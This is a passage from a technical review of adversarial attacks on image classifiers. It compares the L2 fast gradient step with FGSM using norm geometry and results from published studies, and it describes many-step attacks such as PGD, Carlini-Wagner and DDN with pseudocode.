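If k derivatives have the same absolute value and the rest are zero, PR is exactly k. In general it lies between 1, when one pixel carries the whole gradient, and d, when all pixels matter equally. The four-pixel gradient has a PR of 36/12 = 3. (Mehouachi and Jabari use this number to choose the norm during adversarial training.)

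A useful reference case is a gradient whose entries are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average absolute value of such an entry is σ√(2/π), and its root mean square is σ. For large d, the cosine is therefore close to

cos θ ≈ √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

This is an angle of about 37°, whatever the size of the image. The participation ratio is about 64% of d, or roughly 1,960 pixel values on CIFAR-10. A gradient with more very large and very small entries has a lower cosine. Entries from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, give a cosine of 0.71, or an angle of 45°.

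Real gradients need not be Gaussian, but some evidence suggests that the cosine is fairly stable. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, using several defences at different strengths. When they plotted the average L2 norm of each network's gradients against the average L1 norm, the points fell almost on a straight line, with the same slope for every training method. The ratio of the two norms determines the cosine, so this suggests that the typical angle varied little between those networks. These are averages, so individual images could still differ a lot.

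### Each step wins under its own norm

The angle gives the exact cost of taking the sign when both steps have the same L2 length. Call that length r. The L2 step raises the linear approximation of the loss by r‖g‖₂. A sign step of the same length moves each pixel by r/√d and raises it by

r‖g‖₁ / √d = r‖g‖₂ · cos θ

Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, the L2 step always gains at least as much as the sign step. In the four-pixel example, the sign step gains 0.6 and the L2 step gains 0.693, and the ratio of the two is this cosine, 0.866. With a Gaussian gradient, the sign step gains about 80% as much as the L2 step.

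Now suppose that no pixel may move by more than ε. The sign step gains ε‖g‖₁. To obey the same limit, the L2 step has to shrink to ε · g/‖g‖∞, the "fast grad. L∞" step described earlier, where ‖g‖∞ is the largest absolute derivative. Its gain is

ε · Σ gᵢ² / ‖g‖∞ = ε · Σ |gᵢ| · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖∞) ≤ ε · Σ |gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁

The inequality holds because no |gᵢ| is larger than ‖g‖∞. This is why the shrunken L2 step gained only 0.4 in the four-pixel example, while the sign step gained 0.6. The two steps gain the same amount only if they point in the same direction.

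Using the wrong step loses more under an L∞ limit than under an L2 limit. Among 3,072 Gaussian entries, the largest is typically about 3.7 times the root mean square. The L2 step must be shrunk until its largest entry fits the L∞ limit, so it achieves only about a third of the sign step's gain. Under an L2 limit, the sign step loses only a fifth of the L2 step's gain. On this calculation, FGSM should work fairly well as an L2 attack, but the L2 method should be a poor L∞ attack.

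### Ways of matching the budgets

Liu and colleagues compared attacks at nearly the same average RMSD, and so at nearly the same average L2 length. Their RMSD was about 23 on the 0–255 scale. For a 224 × 224 image, that is an L2 norm of about 35 on the 0–1 scale, nearly twelve times today's usual budget. Because they matched the average over 100 images, the two attacks could still differ in length on any one image.

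Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, used nearly the same convention but started from an L∞ budget, which was 16 on the 0–255 scale in their main experiments. For the L2 versions of their attacks, they set the budget to 16√N, the L2 length of a full sign step, where N is the number of values in the network's input (d in the notation used here). One of the networks they attacked, Inception v3, takes 299 × 299 images, so its L2 budget was about 32.5 on the 0–1 scale. The same rule gives 24.3 for a 224 × 224 image, about eight times the customary 3.0.

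Some empirical evidence supports converting by √d. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues rescaled their training budgets this way, L2 and L∞ training produced nearly the same gradient size, vulnerability and accuracy. But equal length can favor the L2 step when comparing attacks, because it guarantees that step at least as large a linear gain as the sign step and lets individual pixels move well beyond the original L∞ limit.

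**Separate customary budgets.** Most current benchmarks treat the two norms as separate problems. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, describes L∞ and L2 as the most studied settings. Separate budgets make it easy to compare defences within one norm, but a success rate at L2 0.5 and another at L∞ 8/255 reveal very little about which direction is better. The linear gains are ε₂‖g‖₂ and ε∞‖g‖₁, where ε₂ and ε∞ are the two budgets, so the L2 attack has the larger gain only if

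PR < (ε₂ / ε∞)²

On CIFAR-10 the right-hand side is 254, so the gradient would have to be concentrated in fewer than 254 of the 3,072 pixel values for the L2 attack to gain more than the sign attack. The threshold is about 36,600 on ImageNet and 25 on MNIST. A gradient with Gaussian entries would be far above all three thresholds. With such a gradient and the usual budgets, the L2 attack would get about 36% of the sign attack's gain on CIFAR-10 and 62% on ImageNet. If the L2 attack fools fewer images at these budgets, it is probably because its budget is smaller.

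An attacker can look for the smallest perturbation that changes each image's label instead of fixing ε. Rony and colleagues note that this is generally harder. An attack can easily enforce a limit on the perturbation by projecting back onto the allowed region, but there is no such simple projection onto the images that the classifier gets wrong. The search is simpler for a one-step attack, because the direction is fixed and only the length has to vary.

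Liu and colleagues increased the step length in increments of 0.1 instead of using a binary search, because the predicted label can become wrong, then correct, then wrong again as the step grows. A binary search may therefore miss the smallest step that causes an error. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses a binary search on ε to draw curves of success rate against budget, which is faster but carries that risk for one-step attacks.

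The smallest successful perturbations also give a curve showing the share of images that withstand the attack at each budget ε, which is the share whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε. Scionis and colleagues argue for reporting this curve because a single budget can give a misleading ranking of networks. They varied the budget for AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks and 10 defended ImageNet networks. With L2 budgets, 17 of the CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. With L∞ budgets, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places.

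This method still requires a choice of norm. Suppose the label in the four-pixel example changes once the linearised loss has risen by 0.6. The sign step that achieves this has an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 0.2. The L2 step that achieves it is (0.15, −0.05, 0.05, −0.05), with an L∞ norm of 0.15 and an L2 norm of 0.173. Each attack again has the smaller perturbation in its own norm. The most informative comparison would therefore measure each attack's smallest successful perturbation in both norms.

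### How clipping changes the budget

All these calculations assume that the step keeps every pixel within its valid range. If it doesn't, clipping cancels part of the step. A clipped sign step is still the best possible under the linear approximation, because each pixel moves as far in the harmful direction as the budget and the valid range allow. A clipped L2 step generally isn't, because clipping some pixels leaves part of the shared budget unused, and the other pixels could have used it to move further.

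This can reverse the result at equal length. The table applies both steps to the four pixels from the earlier clipping example, which start at (0.9, 0, 0.5, 0.5). Each step has a length of 0.2 before clipping.

| Step after clipping | Perturbation | L2 norm | Linear gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | (0.1, 0, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.173 | 0.5 |
| L2 step | (0.1, 0, 0.058, −0.058) | 0.129 | 0.416 |
| L2 step, rescaled to use the whole budget | (0.1, 0, 0.122, −0.122) | 0.2 | 0.545 |

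Clipping leaves the ordinary L2 step shorter than its budget allows, which makes it less effective than the sign step. To use the full budget, the attacker scales up the gradient before clipping until the clipped perturbation's length equals the L2 budget. This gives the best L2 step within the valid range.

We can roughly estimate how much clipping shortens a step on MNIST by assuming that every pixel is fully black or fully white and that its derivative is equally likely to be positive or negative. Clipping then removes half the changes, because they point outside the valid range. This halves the squared length of the sign step, so its L2 norm falls from 8.4 to about 5.9. An L2 step of the same initial length loses at least as much on average, since clipping also shortens any change larger than 1. Real digits have some grey edges, and their gradients are not independent of their pixel values,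 so the actual reduction will differ.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, clipping reduces a sign step of 8/255 only at pixels within 8 levels of black or white. An L2 step of 0.5 makes smaller changes on average, so it usually loses even less to clipping. Papers that report the distance after clipping avoid most of this confusion, because a nominal ε only gives an upper limit on that distance.

### Neither norm measures visibility well

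The purpose of a budget is usually to keep the change small enough that a person would still give the image its original label, and ideally wouldn't notice the change at all. Rony and colleagues concede that the L2 norm does not capture perceptual similarity perfectly. They defend it partly because computer vision already uses a closely related measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), to compare image compression methods. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

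PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(√d / ‖δ‖₂) decibels

and a higher value means less distortion. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of L2 length 0.5 has a PSNR of about 41 decibels, while a full sign step of 8/255 has about 30. By this measure the customary L∞ budget permits a considerably larger distortion.

But PSNR, like the L2 norm, doesn't depend on where the changes are. An L2 norm of 0.5 could be a change of about two levels in every pixel value or a single coloured dot. A small L∞ budget rules out the dot, but the L∞ norm is the same whether one pixel changes by 8 levels or all of them do. Neither norm distinguishes a flat sky, where faint noise is easy to see, from a patch of grass, where it isn't. Both norms can also be large for a change that a viewer would hardly notice, such as shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel.

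Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give a partial argument for the √d conversion. The conversion keeps the ratio of the image's L2 norm to the perturbation's largest possible L2 norm the same across norms and image sizes, so the converted budgets might correspond to a constant threshold of human perception. They did not test this on people, and they leave finding a norm that matches perception to separate work. The perceptual score on which Rozsa and colleagues' raw-gradient images beat FGSM came from a formula designed to imitate human judgement rather than from people's ratings. In 2018, Rony and colleagues still considered finding a differentiable measure of perceptual similarity, which an attack could optimise directly, an open research problem.

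## The first success-rate comparisons on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 2016–2017

Two early studies measured how often the L2 step and the sign step succeed, and they got different results largely because they held different things fixed. In 2016 Liu and colleagues found that the L2 step fooled classifiers on more ImageNet images than the sign step did. In 2017 Chen, Sharma and colleagues found in *EAD* that the sign step succeeded more often on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

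### Equal length: five ImageNet networks

Liu and colleagues used five networks: VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three depths of ResNet (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152). They picked 100 validation images that all five classified correctly, so every later mistake was due to the attack. They computed each untargeted attack with the gradient of one network, the source, then tested the attacked images on all five.

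The average RMSD was about 23 on the 0–255 scale, which is very large. Liu and colleagues chose this level to match an attack that takes 100 optimisation steps. At an RMSD between 1.2 and 1.6, that attack fooled its source network on every image, but the other networks still classified 84–100% of the images correctly. It transferred well only when they raised the distortion to about 23, so they used the same distortion for the single-step attacks.

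The table shows the share of images that the networks still classified correctly, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The columns for the other networks are averages over the four networks that did not supply the gradient.

| Source network | L2 step, source | L2 step, other networks | Sign step, source | Sign step, other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 14.5% | 12% | 22.3% |
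| ResNet-101 | 4% | 16.5% | 13% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 20.8% | 10% | 27.5% |
| VGG-16 | 1% | 14.5% | 0% | 19.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 21.5% | 2% | 38.0% |
| Average | 3.0% | 17.6% | 7.4% | 26.5% |

The L2 step therefore had a success rate of 97% on the source network and 82% on the others, against 93% and 74% for the sign step. With 100 images, one image is one percentage point, so the gap for any single pair of networks means little. But the L2 step did better in 19 of the 20 pairs with different source and target networks, and tied in the other. These 20 comparisons aren't independent, since they all use the same 100 images.

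The L2 step's perturbations were slightly larger, with an average RMSD between 23.4 and 23.8, depending on the source, compared with 23.1 for the sign step. This 1–3% difference favoured the L2 step but is probably too small to explain the nine-point gap.

For GoogLeNet, the sign step's poorer transfer can't be explained by a weaker effect on the source network. Both steps fooled GoogLeNet on nearly every image, yet the other networks correctly classified 38% of the sign-step images made using GoogLeNet and only 21.5% of the L2 images.

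The gap is wider in top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the network's five highest-ranked labels. On the other networks, average top-5 accuracy was 36% after the L2 step and 49% after the sign step, so the L2 step also pushed the true label further down the ranking.

Liu and colleagues also varied the step length, looking for the shortest step computed from VGG-16's gradient that fooled both VGG-16 and ResNet-152 on each image. The L2 step fooled both models on all 100 images with an RMSD below 81, while the sign step needed up to 87. They suggest that the L2 step does better because it minimises the L2 norm, which is proportional to RMSD. At an RMSD of 81, the typical change is nearly a third of the range from black to white, so the hardest images needed a very visible perturbation with either method.

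Random noise of the same size causes far fewer errors than an L2 step. Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to each image 100 times, and at an average RMSD of 23.6 the five networks still classified between 67% and 86% of the noisy images correctly. Their average accuracy was about 77%, compared with 18% on images altered by an L2 step computed on a different network.

The networks also tended to make the same mistakes. When two of them both misclassified an image attacked with VGG-16's gradient, they gave the same wrong label 21% of the time after an L2 step and 24% of the time after a sign step, averaged over all pairs. Labels chosen at random from the 999 wrong ones would almost never match.

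### Combining several networks

An attacker can also compute one gradient through several networks to try to fool a network outside the group. Liu and colleagues averaged the output probabilities of four networks, took a single step to raise the loss of that average, and tested the result on a fifth. They did this with each of the five networks held out in turn, at a lower RMSD of about 17.

The two steps were almost equally effective. The held-out network classified 20.6% of images correctly after the L2 step and 22.4% after the sign step, a difference of nine images in 500 tests. The four networks in the group averaged 9.6% and 9.9%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the single-network results because the distortion was smaller, with an RMSD of 17 instead of 23. Even with less distortion, the sign step transferred better from four networks than from one, but the L2 step did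 not.

The 100-step attack did much better against the same groups, leaving the held-out network with at most 6% accuracy. Liu and colleagues think single steps do worse because different networks' gradients are nearly perpendicular. The average cosine between two networks' gradients was between 0.01 and 0.04. They infer that the group's gradient must also be almost perpendicular to each member's, but this doesn't follow. If four gradients are equally long and perpendicular to each other, their sum is at 60° to each of them. By the linear approximation, an L2 step along that sum then raises each network's loss half as much as a step of the same length along the network's own gradient.

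### Targeted single steps almost never worked on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues gave each image a target label very different in meaning from its true one. At an RMSD of about 23.6, the L2 step produced the target label on its source network for 1% of images. They tabulated targeted sign steps only for groups of four networks, where the L2 and sign steps each succeeded on at most 1% of images, even at an RMSD of 30 or 31. The 100-step attack produced the target label on the source network for every image, with about the same distortion as the single-network L2 step.

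Their explanation is geometric. A single-step attack computes one direction, u. Before clipping, every image it can produce has the form x + t·u for some distance t, so these images all lie on one straight line through the original image, x. A larger budget only lets the attacker go further along that line. An untargeted attack succeeds if the line enters the region of any of the 999 wrong labels, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if it enters the region of the target label.

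To see how many labels small changes to an image could produce, Liu and colleagues took a photograph of an anemone fish and mapped the predicted labels on a plane through it. One axis was the gradient of VGG-16 and the other was a random perpendicular direction. The plane contained between 9 and 21 of the 1,000 labels, depending on the network, so any line within it contains at most that many.

This supports the explanation but does not settle it, because the evidence comes from one photograph and uses the gradient that leads away from the correct label, not one that leads towards a chosen label. A targeted step at least starts in a direction that makes its target more likely. But Liu and colleagues also report that most targeted single steps failed even on the network used to compute them, however large the distortion, as one would expect if the line usually misses the target region.

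### Smallest successful step: three datasets

Chen and colleagues ran the fast gradient attacks for comparison with their own elastic-net attack, which takes many steps and penalises a mixture of the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm. All the attacks were targeted.

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they attacked networks with the designs that Carlini and Wagner had used, on 1,000 correctly classified test images each. For ImageNet, they attacked Inception v3 on 100 images, with nine wrong classes as possible targets. They report three cases:

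- In the average case, the target is a random wrong label.
- In the best case, it is whichever wrong label is easiest to reach for that image.
- In the worst case, it is the hardest one, so an attack succeeds only if it can reach that label too.

For each image, they tried 1,000 values of ε instead of fixing a budget, and kept the smallest one that produced the target label. With pixel values between 0 and 1, ε ranged from 0.001 to 1 for the sign step and from 0.01 to 10 for the L2 step. If no value worked, the attack counted as a failure. The distortions in the table are averages over successful attacks only.

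| Dataset and target | L2 step: success | L2 norm | L∞ norm | Sign step: success | L2 norm | L∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 99.4% | 2.245 | 0.574 | 99.9% | 4.002 | 0.193 |
| MNIST, random | 34.6% | 3.284 | 0.747 | 42.5% | 6.09 | 0.296 |
| MNIST, hardest | 0% | – | – | 0% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 99.5% | 0.421 | 0.05 | 100% | 0.595 | 0.011 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 42.8% | 1.157 | 0.136 | 52.3% | 2.373 | 0.047 |
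| CIFAR-10, hardest | 0.7% | 3.115 | 0.369 | 0.6% | 4.554 | 0.086 |
| ImageNet, easiest | 12% | 2.29 | 0.087 | 19% | 45.76 | 0.115 |
| ImageNet, random | 1% | 6.823 | 0.25 | 3% | 7.102 | 0.014 |
| ImageNet, hardest | 0% | – | – | 0% | – | – |

With a random target, the sign step succeeded more often than the L2 step on all three datasets. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the gaps were 8 and 9.5 points, which is larger than chance would normally produce with 1,000 images. On ImageNet, the sign step succeeded on three images and the L2 step on one, which is too few to be evidence either way.

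The linear approximation predicts that the L2 step will have the smaller L2 norm and the sign step the smaller L∞ norm, and the measured distortions mostly fit this. On CIFAR-10 with random targets, the successful L2 steps had about half the L2 norm of the successful sign steps and nearly three times their L∞ norm. The exception is the easiest-target case on ImageNet, where the sign step's average distortion was larger in both norms.

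The MNIST figures also fit the earlier estimate that clipping removes about half the squared length of a sign step. An unclipped step with an L∞ norm of 0.296 would have an L2 norm of 8.3. Chen and colleagues measured an average L2 norm of 6.09, and the square of that is 54% of the square of 8.3.

### Ten steps instead of one

The same tables include versions of both attacks that take ten steps of ε/10, computing a new gradient each time and clipping the result to the budget. With random targets, both versions succeeded on every image in all three datasets.

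| Dataset, random target | L2 version: L2 norm | L∞ norm | Sign version: L2 norm | L∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.41 | 0.561 | 3.472 | 0.227 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.489 | 0.054 | 0.68 | 0.018 |
| ImageNet | 2.358 | 0.086 | 2.079 | 0.01 |

The ten-step attacks succeeded on at least 99.8% of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, even for the hardest targets. On ImageNet, the L2 version reached the hardest target on 96% of images, and the sign version reached it on all of them.

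The single-step attacks therefore had low success rates because they could not change direction, not because their perturbation budget was too small. On CIFAR-10, ten L2 steps reached a random target on every image, with an average L2 norm of 0.489. One L2 step reached it on fewer than half the images, with an average norm of 1.157 when it succeeded.

On ImageNet, oddly, the ten-step sign attack produced perturbations with a smaller L2 norm than the ten-step L2 attack did, but only with harder targets. When the target was the easiest label, the L2 attack had the smaller L2 norm (0.95 against 1.163). The L2 step is optimal for a linear loss, but ten such steps need not be optimal for a curved one. This doesn't explain why the sign attack would produce smaller perturbations.

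### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies differ most in what they held fixed. Liu and colleagues gave both steps nearly the same average L2 length and counted how often each fooled the classifier, so their success rates compare the two directions at that length. Chen and colleagues let the length vary, so their success rate measures how often moving in a given direction reaches the target class at any length within the search range. A sign step that needs an L2 norm of 20 and an L2 step that needs 0.5 both count as successes.

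The search range also favoured the sign step. Chen and colleagues chose the ranges to cover the distortions of the elastic-net and Carlini–Wagner attacks, not to give the two single steps the same maximum L2 length. The L2 search stopped at a length of 10, while the sign search went up to ε = 1, where the full step has an L2 length of 28 on MNIST and 55 on CIFAR-10 before clipping. At ε = 1, clipping sets every pixel value with a non-zero derivative to its minimum or maximum, whatever its original value. On ImageNet, the successful sign steps in the easiest-target case had an average L2 norm of 45.76, more than four times the longest L2 step in the search.

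The "FGM-L1" attack in the same paper offers a check on how much the range of step lengths mattered. It divides the gradient by its L1 norm, so it moves along the same line as the L2 step and differs only in which lengths it tries. Its search went up to an L1 budget of 1,000. Since the L1 norm of a perturbation is at most √d times its L2 norm, that budget corresponds to an L2 length of at least 36 on MNIST and 18 on CIFAR-10 before clipping.

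With this wider search range, the L2 step succeeded on 39.0% of MNIST images instead of 34.6%, and on 48.8% of CIFAR-10 images instead of 42.8%. This narrowed its gap to the sign step to 3.5 points on both datasets, small enough to be chance on 1,000 images. The L2 step's lower success rate was therefore probably due more to the search range than to its direction. Some of the improvement could also be chance, if the random targets differed between runs.

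Whether an attack is targeted matters at least as much. Liu and colleagues' main results are untargeted, while all of Chen and colleagues' are targeted. Both groups tested targeted single steps against ImageNet networks and found that the L2 and sign steps almost always fail. In Chen and colleagues' easiest-target case, which is close to an untargeted attack when there are only ten classes, both steps succeeded more than 99% of the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

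The loss functions also differed. Chen and colleagues used the training loss for the target label. For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues used a variant of cross-entropy that gives the same direction as cross-entropy itself, so the difference that matters is which label the loss refers to. The images and networks were different too. Chen and colleagues attacked Inception v3, which was not among Liu and colleagues' five networks.

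The average distortions can also mislead because they leave out failed attacks. Suppose attack A fools only an easy image, with an L2 distortion of 0.5, while attack B fools the same image at 0.5 and a hard image at 3. Attack B's average is 1.75, which looks three and a half times worse, even though it did as well on the easy image and better on the hard one. On CIFAR-10 with random targets, the sign step succeeded on about 95 more images than the L2 step. If those were mostly hard images, they raised the sign step's average distortion.

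The easiest-target results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 largely avoid this problem because both steps succeeded on almost every image. The L2 step's average L2 norm was 29% smaller than the sign step's on CIFAR-10 and 44% smaller on MNIST. For a linear loss without clipping, the ratio of the two lengths would equal the cosine of the angle between the steps. A gradient with Laplace-distributed entries would give a cosine of 0.71, which matches the CIFAR-10 ratio. This check is rough because each attack could pick a different easiest label and the ratios are of averages. But it fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the L2 step is more efficient than the sign step when length is measured in the L2 norm.

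### A longer step need not succeed more often

On ImageNet, raising FGSM's ε did hardly any extra damage. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues report that Inception v3's error rate under FGSM was about 63–69% for ε from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. The network also misclassifies about 22% of clean images, so the attack causes only part of this error. The plateau shows that an attacker often can't make up for a poor direction by taking a longer step, which would always work if the loss were linear.

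The error does rise eventually. When Kurakin and colleagues increased ε to 128 in their study of printed and photographed adversarial images, accuracy fell to almost zero, but the noise had destroyed the image content and people could not recognise the pictures either.

A longer step can even make an attack slightly less effective. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* includes a one-step sign attack towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The first row below gives the accuracies of an ordinarily trained Inception v3 under this attack, counting any wrong label as an error. The second row gives its accuracies under a many-step attack towards the same label.

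| Attack towards the least likely label | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Many steps | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

When the single step at ε = 16 failed to change an image's classification, a perturbation in a different direction within the same size limit would nearly always have succeeded.

The cause is the curvature of the loss. Suppose that the loss rises at a rate s at the start of the step, and that this rate falls by k for every unit of distance. After a distance r, the loss has risen by

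s·r − ½·k·r²

The rise in loss is largest at r = s/k, where it equals s²/(2k), and beyond that the loss falls. With s = 2 and k = 1, the loss rises by at most 2, at a distance of 2, and is back where it started at a distance of 4. If the label changes only after a rise of 2.5, no step in this direction will change it. In a real network the rate doesn't fall so smoothly, and it may rise again further out, but the gradient at the original image is still a poor guide to the loss far away. A many-step attack avoids much of this problem by computing a new gradient before each small step.

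Liu and colleagues saw this in their map of the anemone fish. Moving backwards along VGG-16's gradient made the correct label more likely at first, but the label changed much sooner in that direction than in a random one. They attribute this to the gradient changing direction as the distortion grows, so that the original direction stops helping.

The argument applies to any fixed direction, so the L2 step has the same weakness. At the RMSD of 23 in Liu and colleagues' comparison, the linear approximation is no longer reliable, so the L2 step's larger predicted gain at equal length cannot by itself explain why it succeeded on more images.

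### Newer comparisons

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the ImageNet networks date from 2014 and 2015 and Liu and colleagues' distortion is far above today's usual L2 limit. A search for newer work found no direct comparison of the two single-step attacks from 2025 or 2026, on recent or older networks. Papers still introduce them together. For example, *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) defines FGSM and then the L2 step as its extension to an L2 limit, before moving on to many-step methods.

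In *AttackBench*, the closest thing to a modern comparison, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks under the same conditions. They tested untargeted attacks on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, using one undefended network and four defended ones. For each image they searched for the smallest ε at which a single step succeeded. With no upper limit on ε, the L2 step and the sign step had the same average success rate, 97.6%. Chen and colleagues' rates of 43% and 52% on CIFAR-10 were for random targets, which again suggests that targeting made most of the difference.

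Cinà and colleagues rank attacks by a score they call optimality. For each norm and image, they treat the smallest perturbation found by any tested attack as the best possible result. An attack scores 100 if it matches the best result on every image, and 0 if it never succeeds within the smallest budget at which the best results fool the network on every image.

The L2 step scored 37.9 and the sign step 62.9, and both were among the five worst attacks in their norm. The sign step also had the higher score on each of these three defended networks:

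| Defence | L2 step | Sign step |
|---|---|---|
| Certified defence | 46 | 84 |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 26 | 62 |
| Gradient obfuscation | 38 | 52 |

The L2 step's score is relative to the best L2 attacks, and the sign step's is relative to the best L∞ attacks, so the sign step's better score doesn't make it the stronger attack. But at least on these five networks, a single step falls further short of the best attacks under an L2 budget than under an L∞ budget.

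## L2 attacks that take many steps, 2017–2026

A single L2 step cannot change direction, so most of the strongest L2 attacks take many shorter steps and compute a new gradient before each one. Many still step along the normalised gradient.

### Projected gradient descent with an L2 budget

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard many-step attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, called it the most popular white-box attack. With an L2 budget of ε and steps of length α, it works like this:

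```
1  δ ← random vector with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε
2  repeat K times:
3      g ← gradient of J(x + δ, y) with respect to the image
4      δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂
5      if ‖δ‖₂ > ε: δ ← ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂
6      δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
7  return x + δ
```

**Line 1** picks a random starting point. Runs from different starting points can end at different images, so an attacker can repeat the attack and keep any image that fools the classifier. Some versions start from the original image instead, and a single step of those with α = ε is exactly the L2 fast gradient method.

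Line 4 gives every step the same length, which matters more here than in a one-step attack. Rony and colleagues point out that the cross-entropy often starts close to zero and rises by several orders of magnitude during an attack. The size of the gradient changes with it, so no fixed multiple of the raw gradient would work for the whole attack.

**Line 5** is the projection, which brings the perturbation δ back within the budget. The nearest point of an L2 ball lies on the straight line to its centre, so the attack only has to shrink δ. Suppose δ for the earlier four-pixel image is (0.173, −0.058, 0.058, −0.058), which uses the whole budget of 0.2, and the gradient there is (0, −1, 2, −2). A step with α = 0.1 gives (0.173, −0.091, 0.124, −0.124), which has a length of 0.263. Shrinking it to 0.2 gives (0.132, −0.069, 0.095, −0.095). The first pixel's change shrinks by about a quarter even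 though its derivative is zero, because the pixels share one budget.

The L∞ version of PGD adds α · sign(g) and then clips each pixel's change to between −ε and ε. If the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) with ε = 0.1, another step with the same gradient changes nothing, because every pixel it would move is already at its limit. A pixel at its limit moves again only when its derivative changes sign.

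**Line 6** clips the pixels to their valid range. Clipping can only shorten δ, so the result satisfies both limits, but it isn't always the closest valid point to where line 4 ended. In the L∞ version, both limits apply to each pixel separately, so clipping does find the closest point.

The hardest setting to choose is α. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed α the loss levels off after a few steps unless α is extremely small, and an extremely small α doesn't produce better results. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with α = 2ε and checks progress at set checkpoints. In a 100-step run, the first three come after 22, 41 and 57 steps. APGD halves α if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if α has stayed the same since then and the best loss hasn't improved. After halving α, it continues from the best point found so far. It also uses momentum, which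 carries over part of the previous move.

Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy, the share of images a network still classifies correctly under attack, on 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. With the cross-entropy loss, robust accuracy averaged 54.0% under APGD and 54.8% under the PGD setting that most often did best. The gain is small, but APGD needs no tuning. APGD also did best most often on networks trained to resist L2 attacks.

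### Searching for the shortest perturbation

Other attacks search for the smallest perturbation that succeeds instead of working within a fixed limit on its size. DeepFool, an untargeted attack from 2016, treats the network as linear, takes the shortest step to the class boundary, and repeats until the label changes. Its first step is essentially the one Huang and colleagues tried in 2015.

The attack that Carlini and Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* was the strongest L2 attack for about two years. It minimises a sum of two terms:

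‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i, meaning the network's score before the softmax, and t is the target class. f is positive while any other class has a higher logit than the target. With κ = 0, f reaches zero when the target's logit equals the highest of the others, and after that only the length of δ can be reduced. A larger κ makes the attack aim for a more confident misclassification.

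Clipping would interfere with the optimiser, so Carlini and Wagner write the attacked image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for every w, and optimise w. They use Adam, which adapts the step size for each coordinate, so the attack doesn't use the normalised L2 step. The L2 norm appears only in the first term of the sum.

The attack also has to find a good value of c for each image, so it runs the whole optimisation several times with different values. If c is too small, the label doesn't change, and if it is too large, the perturbation is longer than necessary. Carlini and Wagner tried seven functions as f, and cross-entropy performed worst. Its gradient changes so much during the optimisation that no single c suits the whole run. They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example.

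With random targets, the attack succeeded on every image, and its perturbations had an average L2 norm of 1.76 on MNIST, 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet. In the same test on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues' single L2 step failed on more than half the images, and its successful perturbations were on average more than three times as large.

### The decoupled direction and norm attack

Rony and colleagues wanted to avoid the search for c. On MNIST, they found that the best value ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ depending on the image, a factor of about 65,000. Their decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN), published in 2018, has no such constant. It uses the gradient only to choose a direction, and the classifier's current label to decide whether the perturbation should be longer or shorter:

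```
1  δ ← 0,  r ← 1
2  for k = 1 to K:
3      g ← gradient of J(x + δ, y); if targeted: g ← −g
4      wrong ← is x + δ misclassified (or, if targeted, given the target label)?
5      δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂
6      if wrong: r ← (1 − γ) · r
7      otherwise: r ← (1 + γ) · r
8      δ ← r · δ / ‖δ‖₂
9      δ ← round(clip(x + δ, 0, 1)) − x, rounding to 256 levels
10 return the successful x + δ with the smallest ‖δ‖₂
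```

Line 5 is the same as the step in L2 PGD. Line 8 always puts the perturbation on a sphere of radius r, lengthening it if necessary, whereas PGD only pulls back perturbations that have left the ball.

Rony and colleagues set γ to 0.05 and gradually reduced α from 1 to 0.01. If the classifier labels the original image correctly, the first pass raises r to 1.05, so the first image DDN produces is, apart from rounding, the result of a single L2 step with ε = 1.05. That step is usually much too long on CIFAR-10, where the perturbations DDN finally found had an average norm of about 0.15. Shrinking r from 1.05 to 0.15 takes 38 consecutive reductions.

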